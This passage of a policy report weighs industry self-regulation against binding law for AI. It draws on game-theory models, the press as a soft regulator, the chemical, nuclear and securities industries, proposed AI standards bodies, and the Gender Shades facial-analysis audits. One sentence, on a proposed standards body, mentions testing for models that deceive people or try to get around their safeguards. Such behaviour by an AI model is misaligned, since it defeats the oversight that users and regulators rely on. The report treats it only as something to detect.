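The prize is so large that the other sums barely matter. If both developers are safe, the prize is worth an average of 50 per round to each. If both are unsafe, they finish sooner and the average rises to 75, but they keep the prize only if they avoid a disaster. If the probability of disaster is r, the pair does better by being unsafe when 75(1 − r) is greater than 50, that is, when r is below one-third.

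An unsafe developer racing against a safe one does better still, because it takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round. Safe development tends to spread through the population only if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 50 to be greater than (150 + 75)(1 − r), so the risk r must be above about 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development takes over.

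Punishing every unsafe developer helps in that middle range. But when the risk is below one-third, it suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this mistake if it knew the risk, but it often can't know until many people are using the technology, which is by then hard to control.

Han and colleagues propose a voluntary agreement. Before a race, each of two developers can offer to develop safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one then breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can punish the offender by slowing its progress. Developers that never signed face no punishment. In a model with a population of 100, developers that openly took risks and refused to sign became dominant when the risk was low. At medium risk, the most successful developers signed, kept the agreement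 and punished those that broke it. When the risk was high, developers acted safely without any agreement. Some offenders survived if punishing them slowed the punisher just as much.

Developers in this study are free to sign an agreement, but those who sign face a penalty for cheating, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreements through legal contracts. A company that can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes faces no such penalty, so the results do not support purely voluntary promises, despite the study's title.

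The warning about over-regulation also depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the unsafe developer. If a disaster also did as much harm to the public as the prize is worth, unsafe development would be beneficial only when the risk was below one-sixth, instead of one-third. For a product that could injure many outsiders, a strict rule would be a mistake much less often than under the original figures.

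### The press as a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market with no government enforcement, where users have only the press to guide them. Developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs more to make. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product, pay for a careful news outlet's advice or follow a free outlet that guesses at random. They benefit from safe products and lose from unsafe ones, while the developer gains whenever someone adopts its product.

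In the main example, an adoption is worth 0.4 to the developer, safety costs 0.1, and the careful outlet is right 90% of the time. If every user follows that outlet, a safe developer reaches 90% of them and an unsafe one reaches 10%. The difference is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than the cost of safety. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, the difference would be worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is less than the cost. Reporting therefore has to be accurate as well as frequent to make safety profitable.

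Once nearly all products are safe, users can save money by adopting everything without checking, so demand for good reporting falls. The payoffs in one of the study's examples imply that this happens when more than about 88% of developers are safe. Unsafe developers then start to exploit the trusting users, careful reporting becomes worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats.

Sometimes the cycle never starts. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the model from 1,172,286 different starting points, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In one example, the population kept cycling if half the developers were safe at the start, but collapsed if only 45% were. Nobody knows how likely each starting point is in reality, so the 38.6% is not a forecast. The researchers also simulated smaller populations whose members occasionally tried a new strategy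 at random, and those populations could escape the collapse.

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova and colleagues (2025) found that journalists who investigate developers can bring about safe development even without effective regulators. They recommend that developers and regulators be more transparent, because journalists need information to investigate them.

Both results partly support the defenders of scrutiny. But in the model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, unsafe products hurt only the people who use them, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out biased decisions against minority groups. The model therefore overstates the power of the press when the people harmed are not the users. The researchers think enforcement, mainly by governments, is needed to ensure safety in all circumstances.

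### Self-regulation that forestalls law

Companies can also influence whether a penalty becomes law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that clean up voluntarily to prevent environmental legislation. Campaigning for a law takes citizens time and money, so a company can prevent a campaign by removing enough of the harm that the rest is no longer worth campaigning over.

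Suppose a company does $40 million of harm, a law would remove all of it, and campaigning for that law would cost citizens $15 million. If the company voluntarily removes $26 million of the harm, a campaign would cost more than the $14 million of harm that remains. Citizens are then $26 million better off, slightly more than the $25 million they would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. Such self-regulation can benefit everyone, but the company has no reason to remove the last $14 million. In data on American toxic emissions, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

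The public's gain depends on how easily it can campaign. If a campaign cost $30 million, perhaps because legislators had stopped listening, the company would have to remove only a little over $10 million of the harm. The company could also reverse its changes after the campaigners had disbanded, and they would have to pay to organise again.

Critics accuse technology companies of "ethics washing", a term Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, uses for adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. He cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley, which found that people at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. He also cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group as a graduate student and concluded that talk of "ethical AI" served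 an industry effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes how ethics can be confined to values pages and principles documents while product plans and release schedules determine the real decisions.

In the example above, the company can prevent the campaign either by removing $26 million of the $40 million harm or by persuading citizens that the harm is only $14 million. Persuasion costs the company less and leaves all the harm in place. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), on AI in financial technology, recommends exposing companies that use ethics codes to delay legislation and distinguishing them from companies whose self-regulation works.

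Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use "ethics" to support self-regulation and deregulation, but she criticises opponents who dismiss ethics as a public relations exercise. In her view, moral philosophy is a way of evaluating competing policies, and it does not require self-regulation or any other form of governance. A self-interested motive does not show that a company's ethics programme is empty either. The companies that Maxwell and colleagues studied wanted to avoid a law and still reduced pollution, so critics have to check what a company changed before they can call its programme empty.

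### Companies with a reputation to protect

Defenders of self-correction can reply that real companies face the same rivals, customers and journalists year after year. Suppose the two developers in the earlier table play their game every year, and each does its safety work until it catches the other skipping it. After that, neither does the work again. A developer that cheats earns an extra $17 million in the first year, then $14 million a year instead of $20 million. Cheating does not pay if the developer values a dollar next year at 74 cents or more today (17/23 ≈ 0.74), as an established company normally would.

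The threat is much weaker if cheating is hard to detect. If the rival has only a 10% chance of noticing each year, the developer has to value next year's dollar at about 97 cents for the threat to deter it, and few companies are that patient. Patience also matters less in a race with a decisive prize. In Han and colleagues' main example, the prize is 2,500 times the income that the developers share in a round, so a developer about to win has little to fear from losing future rounds.

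Reputation also affects whether a company repairs a single fault. A famous company that would lose $150 million if the fault were exposed would make the $10 million repair without any law, even if the chance of exposure were only 10%, because its expected loss would be $15 million. A little-known company with only $20 million to lose would refuse even if the chance were 40%, because its expected loss would be $8 million. Voluntary correction by the best-known developers is therefore weak evidence of what obscure ones will do.

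### When self-correction should work

On this theory, companies are most likely to correct themselves when the harm is visible, as it was in Google's search answers. Visible harm is more likely to be exposed, and it lets rivals notice when a competitor has skipped its safety work.

The fix should also be cheap, but the cheapest fix may be superficial. If critics stop looking once the reported example is gone, a $1 million superficial fix protects the company's reputation as well as a $10 million substantive one. A company that cares only about money will choose the superficial fix unless it expects someone to test related cases later.

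It must also be clear who is responsible. A misleading care summary might be the fault of the model's developer, the company that built the software around it or the council that set it up. If the public divided the blame equally among them, the $50 million loss from exposure would shrink to about $17 million each. Even a 50% chance of exposure would then not justify a $10 million repair. Courts face a similar difficulty when deciding who should pay.

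If this argument is right, expensive safety work that customers cannot see should be more common where developers have few rivals. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a shared standard, two developers will both keep to it 81% of the time, but six will all do so only 53% of the time. More rivals should help with faults that customers can see, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another company. The argument would be seriously weakened if companies in crowded markets regularly made expensive repairs to hidden faults with no law in prospect.

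## The case for industry self-regulation backed by law

Supporters of a third position agree with advocates of regulation that companies will neglect hidden, expensive faults unless someone can punish them. They also agree with Google and Thierer that officials know too little about AI, and legislate too slowly, to write detailed rules. They would therefore let the industry write and police most of the rules, and give a public authority the power to step in when the industry fails. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), for example, argues that self-regulation of AI can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others.

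### Persuasion first, penalties later

Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave this position its best-known theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They start by observing that a company may want to make money, protect its reputation and obey the law all at once, and that its managers may disagree about which matters most. A regulator that opens with fines can turn cooperative managers into opponents who hide whatever they can. But companies that care only about money will take advantage of a regulator that never does more than persuade.

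In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only when a company fails to respond. They picture the regulator's options as a pyramid, with most cases ending in a conversation at the base. The higher levels are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. Once the company repairs the fault, the regulator returns to persuasion. The threat of heavy penalties makes persuasion more productive, because both sides know what will happen if the company keeps refusing.

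Suppose a regulator finds similar faults at 100 AI companies, and that talking to a company costs it $10,000 while prosecuting one costs $1 million. If 80 of the companies will fix the fault when asked, talking to all 100 and prosecuting the 20 that refuse costs $21 million, compared with $100 million for prosecuting everyone. But if the regulator can afford only five prosecutions, each of the 20 has a three-in-four chance of avoiding one, and some of the other 80 may question whether their own fix was worth paying for.

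The same approach applies to who writes the rules. A government can first let an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can move to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The government writes detailed rules itself only if that fails too. Frontier developers already have safety policies, so enforced self-regulation would mean giving an agency the power to reject weak policies and punish companies that break approved ones.

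Escalation takes time, and the regulator may discover that a company is uncooperative only after something has gone wrong. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, recalls the 1911 collapse of Pennsylvania's Austin Dam, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. To guard against such a failure, a responsive regulator would have to start well above the base of the pyramid, perhaps by requiring tests before release. Gradual escalation is safer for a fault like Gemma's, although some women would still get too little help while the regulator escalated.

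### Trying out rules before they become law

Legislators can also learn from voluntary promises which rules work. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes a path that starts with individual companies' policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on shared goals, as they did in Seoul in 2024. Practices that prove workable spread through the industry, and legislators can make them compulsory if too many companies ignore them. Wildeford says aviation developed this way, as airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their associations, and federal regulations later built on them.

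Companies can experiment more easily before a law exists, because they can abandon a bad test in an afternoon. Wildeford contrasts this with America's National Environmental Policy Act, which was meant to protect the environment but has held up clean-energy projects, with full reviews sometimes taking more than four or five years.

A voluntary practice can acquire legal force even if no legislature adopts it. In a negligence case, courts often decide what reasonable care required by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for a known danger, a developer that skipped the test will have more trouble defending itself. BBB National Programs makes a similar point about the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary but has become a common reference for judging how well organisations manage AI. However, developers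 may promise less if they expect their promises to become the legal standard.

Regulators also do not always need a new law to act. After a political consultant used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law against prerecorded calls. It fined the consultant $6 million and the company that transmitted the calls $1 million.

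Wildeford doubts that this path is fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to turn good practice into law, but AI systems can go from guessing at random on a task to outperforming people within two or three years. He concludes that governments should welcome voluntary commitments as a start and prepare to go further.

### How three other industries policed themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on issues such as pollution and plant safety that every member had to adopt. During the programme's first decade, members reported their own progress and did not need an outside inspector to verify it. The association could in principle expel a member, but it had no working system of penalties.

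King and Lenox (2000) tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme seems to have improved the reputation of poor performers without requiring them to perform better. King and Lenox could discover this only because the law required both members and non-members to disclose their emissions.

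The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents at chemical plants by roughly two-thirds. In a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they found that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, voluntary codes for AI should do more to prevent highly visible failures than to correct biases that are hard to notice.

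The American nuclear industry set up a much more demanding system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies feared another accident at any one plant could end nuclear power for them all. INPO regularly sent teams that included engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. It kept the plants' grades from the public but showed the industry's chief executives how their plants compared at a private annual meeting, where few wanted to rank last in front of their peers.

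INPO could not fine a company or close a plant. It could embarrass a chief executive or appeal to the company's board, and a bad grade could raise insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, had the power to close plants. Rees shows why this mattered through the example of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company replaced its top management.

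Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two per reactor each year in the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did.

American stockbrokers answer to a private body with far more power, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. A brokerage must join FINRA to trade securities. Thomas (2026) describes the system in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published by the legal site Lawfare. FINRA writes the rules, examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a broker, order repayment to customers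 or ban someone from the industry for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and finally to a federal court. The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules, though minor changes take effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. A major revision often takes a few months.

The government was supposed to stay in the background while the securities exchanges policed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that it would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. According to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a Cato Institute commentary (Frazier, 2026), the exchanges did not police themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review their decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

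FINRA's predecessor missed a serious problem in the 1990s. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so they could have bought a share at $20 and sold it at $20⅛. If they all avoided odd eighths, the smallest gap became a quarter, and investors paid more for every trade. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, looked at 100 heavily traded stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of them. After newspapers reported this in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft and two other large companies immediately began using odd eighths, which cut the gap between buying and selling prices by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz 1994).

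This is one of the best examples of exposure changing an industry's conduct, although lawsuits followed so quickly that the dealers may have been reacting to them as well as to the publicity. It also shows that an industry body with inspectors and penalties can fail to stop a practice that is profitable for its members. The SEC later required the body to include representatives of the public on its board.

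Public supervision has its own failures. FINRA and the SEC had both examined Bernard Madoff's firm before his fraud collapsed in 2008. Supervision can also weaken over time. According to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*, FINRA is moving some firms from four-year to six-year examination cycles. An AI developer could release and retire several generations of models in that time.

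Self-regulation worked best in nuclear power, where outsiders inspected every plant, a federal agency could close one, and each company had reason to fear the others' mistakes. AI developers may have the same reason to fear a catastrophe at another company, since an attack by one company's model could bring strict laws down on all of them. They have much less reason to fear bias in each other's models. If Google's model understates a woman's illness, for example, Meta loses nothing and may gain a customer.

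### Plans for an AI standards body

The plan that has attracted the most attention is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposes an American standards body modeled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry. The body would set the benchmark scores that qualify a model as "Frontier-class", and developers would voluntarily submit such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

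The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but Hassabis wants the body to build its own secret tests so that companies could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed great enough. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

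Hassabis's rivals agree on the need for testing but want different institutions. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block releases from the agency's first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Only Hassabis would begin with voluntary review and make it compulsory later, shortening Wildeford's path from practice to law to a few months or years.

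By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards body without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that a draft White House order for a federally supervised body had failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies hope to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would punish a member that broke its rules. Unless it gains the power to punish members and a public authority backs that power, it will resemble the early Responsible Care programme more than FINRA.

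The accord that AI companies reached with the White House that month has a similar gap. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can succeed only if binding enforcement or federal oversight reinforces the companies' voluntary efforts. The Peach Bottom case supports this view, because years of private pressure from INPO achieved little until the federal regulator closed the plant.

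Thomas proposes a more detailed legal arrangement, in which Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds, such as computing power or research spending, to join a self-regulatory body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body, since nearly all the major developers already belong to it. Members' fees would fund it, which would let it pay higher salaries than a government department can. The body would write the safety rules, subject to the agency's approval.

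Suppose a new model scored above the limit on a test of its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were bad, the developer would have to make the model safer or keep it off the market. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing. Because every large developer would face the same rules, none would lose business to a less careful rival. Compulsory membership would therefore have the same effect as the penalty in the game between two rival developers, at least for companies subject to American law.

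*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that several private regulators compete to oversee AI developers. The government would decide what results it wanted and license the regulators to achieve them, and each developer would have to buy the services of one regulator. The regulators would have a commercial reason to find better and cheaper ways of keeping AI safe. Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI and Clark a co-founder of Anthropic, but they said that relying too much on self-regulation fails to hold companies to democratic demands.

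Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. The government would have to catch regulators that passed unsafe models, and Thomas argues that this would require it to run its own tests, duplicating the work it had paid others to do. But a few random checks might be enough if a regulator that failed one lost its licence.

Frazier would divide the work by subject. A private body that tests models' hacking skills might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies could write tests and run audits, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a model.

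His reason is partly constitutional. American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private regulator may be unlawful if the government supervises it too loosely, but too much supervision makes it as slow as the agency it was meant to replace. Frazier's division eases this problem by reserving slow procedures for decisions that can destroy a company.

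Thomas's body would deal with catastrophic risks, and Hassabis's tests also focus on the most dangerous abilities. A model that summarised women's care notes badly could pass all of those tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. They want the regulator to set aside money for testing how AI affects people's rights and to reserve seats for public interest groups.

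### Capture and cartels

Critics think a body that the industry funds and helps run is especially at risk of capture, meaning that it starts to serve the companies it oversees. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's public board members must outnumber its industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that the public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

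Thomas replies that technology companies already influence AI policy by lobbying in private, and that a formal body would at least make them argue in public. This is a fair point about the present arrangement, but his design risks letting the companies control the board. FINRA has thousands of members, while an AI body might have a dozen, and Thomas would give each of them a board seat. The board would then need at least 13 independent directors to outvote the companies. He accepts that such a small membership calls for strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene.

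As another safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. A group that represents people who need social care could then see how a model treats men and women and sue if the regulator ignored any difference. This works only if the group can afford experts and lawyers, and if companies cannot capture it too.

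The public authority can also be too political or too weak. Gadinis argues for independent standards and audits in place of a regulator that the White House controls (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Export controls kept Claude Fable off the market for weeks, which shows why a company might worry about political control. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes how recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies by making their rules and penalties easier to challenge, and predicts that self-regulation will matter more as a result. But self-regulation backed by law needs an agency that companies fear, so the same decisions could also make it less effective.

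Competitors could also use a standards body as a cartel, limiting competition for their own benefit. Antitrust law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and a coordinated slowdown would come close to that. Thomas wants a statute to permit cooperation on safety, as one already does for FINRA's members, and an agency to check that companies do not abuse that permission. The Nasdaq dealers are an example of the kind of abuse the agency would need to catch.

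Established companies might also write rules that keep new ones out. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than among small brokerages, because a company that can spend billions of dollars training a model can afford to test it. But some rules would exclude companies however much they spent. If every developer had to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic and OpenAI could comply at little cost because they run their models on computers they own or rent, but a company that lets users download its models could not comply. Such a rule might still be wise, but the companies that gain from it should not decide that alone. Hassabis would put representatives of open-source developers on the board and exempt models below the frontier.

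### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to judge it favorably. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the investments the banks were selling. The public lost trust in the ratings when those investments collapsed.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much the method of paying auditors matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories, as they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from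 a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, because the regulator had accurate readings and could punish the worst offenders.

The industry can pay for audits without corrupting them, as long as a company cannot choose its auditor or withhold the fee. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and allow only neutral money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Each company would have to commit both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

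In Gujarat, a second measurement could show that an auditor's pollution reading was false, but scientists have no settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. AI auditors may therefore be wrong even when they are honest, and dishonesty is harder to catch. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's methods and continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model based on a single test.

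Even a correct finding changes nothing if the company can ignore it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. A regulator backed Gujarat's auditors but not Rickman, who found the bias in Gemma.

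### The facts in dispute

Supporters of all three positions accept a role for outside testing and at least some law. They still disagree partly over questions of value, such as who has the right to decide how society uses AI. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

One disagreement is over whether public exposure leads AI developers to make real fixes. Those who trust public scrutiny expect companies to remove the cause of a fault and competitors to check their own products. Advocates of binding regulation expect companies to remove only the embarrassing example, especially when the people harmed are not their customers. Supporters of self-regulation backed by law expect companies to fix underlying causes mainly when a regulator is watching.

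They also disagree about whether companies keep promises that hurt their business. A promise to delay a profitable model tests this much better than a promise to publish a document, which is easy to keep. If companies keep such promises when a rival is about to overtake them, concern for reputation constrains them more than advocates of regulation believe. If they keep them only when someone can inspect and punish them, the case for a legal backstop is stronger.

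The last dispute is whether binding rules work better than self-correction. A law can fail because nobody enforces it, because companies satisfy its wording without changing their products, or because legislators weaken it before it takes effect. Anyone who wants to replace self-correction with regulation has to compare companies' record with that of actual laws, including those that failed.

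## What published audits of facial analysis changed in products and in research

Auditors of facial analysis software tested several companies' products, published the results, and then tested again. Their work gives unusually good evidence on whether public exposure leads AI developers to make real fixes, because most studies of AI bias test a product only once and can't show what its developer did next.

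### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that classifies faces by gender from IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Each company sold its software as an online service that other companies could build into their products.

Buolamwini and Gebru examined two standard collections of test photographs, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. A product could score well on either and still fail with dark-skinned people. They therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. The portraits were an easy test, since most showed the politician facing the camera in steady light.

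A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru classed types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can look very different. They sorted people into only two sexes because the products did the same.

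They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

IBM's and Face++'s products were not much better than a coin toss for darker-skinned women. This disparity is hard to see in the averages. Microsoft's software was 94% accurate overall, but darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and about 70% of the errors (0.213 × 20.8 ≈ 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points). Poor photographs do not explain the difference, because on the South African portraits, which were of similar quality for every group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women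 and no one else.

Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies notice by sending them the paper, with the companies' names removed, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, 52 days later, on 9 February 2018. Computer security researchers sometimes follow a similar procedure, in which they report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish even if the company hasn't fixed it. IBM used the time to prepare results from an updated version of its system, and Buolamwini presented them alongside the study.

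### The second test

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company.

| Product | In the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 (%) | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 (%) | Error for everyone, August 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
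| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7 |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their products. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft removed 93% of these errors and Face++ 88%, but IBM, the fastest to respond, removed only about half.

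When IBM repeated the audit itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, which made the problem look nearly solved. Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. In the first audit, the software's confidence scores had been very high for lighter-skinned faces and often lower for darker-skinned women, so this rule would have excluded many of the faces that were hardest to classify.

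The repairs cut each product's total error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points without reducing accuracy for other groups, including lighter-skinned men. Companies that fixed this bias therefore also got a better product to sell, which is the most favourable case for self-correction.

### Did the publicity cause the fixes?

Companies often update their software, so the three products might have improved without the audit. The unaudited products from Amazon and Kairos serve as a comparison, but an imperfect one, because nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they cannot say how fast those two products had been improving.

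Starting error rates for Amazon and Kairos are missing, but we can calculate what they would have had to be for the two companies to match the improvement of those in the first audit. To improve as much as Microsoft, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 51% for darker-skinned women, no better than random guessing. To match even IBM, the least improved of the three audited companies, Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, worse than any product in the first audit. The three audited companies therefore probably improved faster than the other two, although neither starting rate is impossible.

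Two companies are too few to settle the question, and Raji and Buolamwini did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because its founder had spoken publicly about Gender Shades.

IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. However, according to Quartz, IBM told the researchers that it had been working on improvements for nine months. If so, IBM began at about the time of the first tests, long before it was told the results, so publicity can't have been the reason it started, though it may have made IBM finish sooner. Gebru was working for Microsoft's research division when she helped expose Microsoft's product, so Microsoft may have been more receptive than most companies.

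The case of Kairos suggests that publishing a finding may not correct a whole industry. The company's founder read the study, took it seriously and said so publicly, but six months later its software still misclassified more than one in five darker-skinned women. Amazon's software did worse, although Amazon had far more money and engineers. Both companies could have run the same test, since the paper described the portraits in enough detail for anyone to collect them.

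Amazon's later record strengthens the case that naming a company matters. The second audit put Amazon in the headlines in January 2019. That October, for *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) retested Amazon and Microsoft and also tested Clarifai, which no public audit had covered, using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon's gender guesses were now only 0.5 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group it classified best. The gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai.

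Celebrity photographs may be easier to analyze than parliamentary portraits, so Amazon's two results are not directly comparable. But Clarifai did badly on the same celebrity photographs, which suggests that the test was still hard enough to reveal a biased product. Amazon's bias became much smaller after the auditors named the company, while Clarifai, which they had never named, still had a large bias.

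### Faults that nobody had publicised

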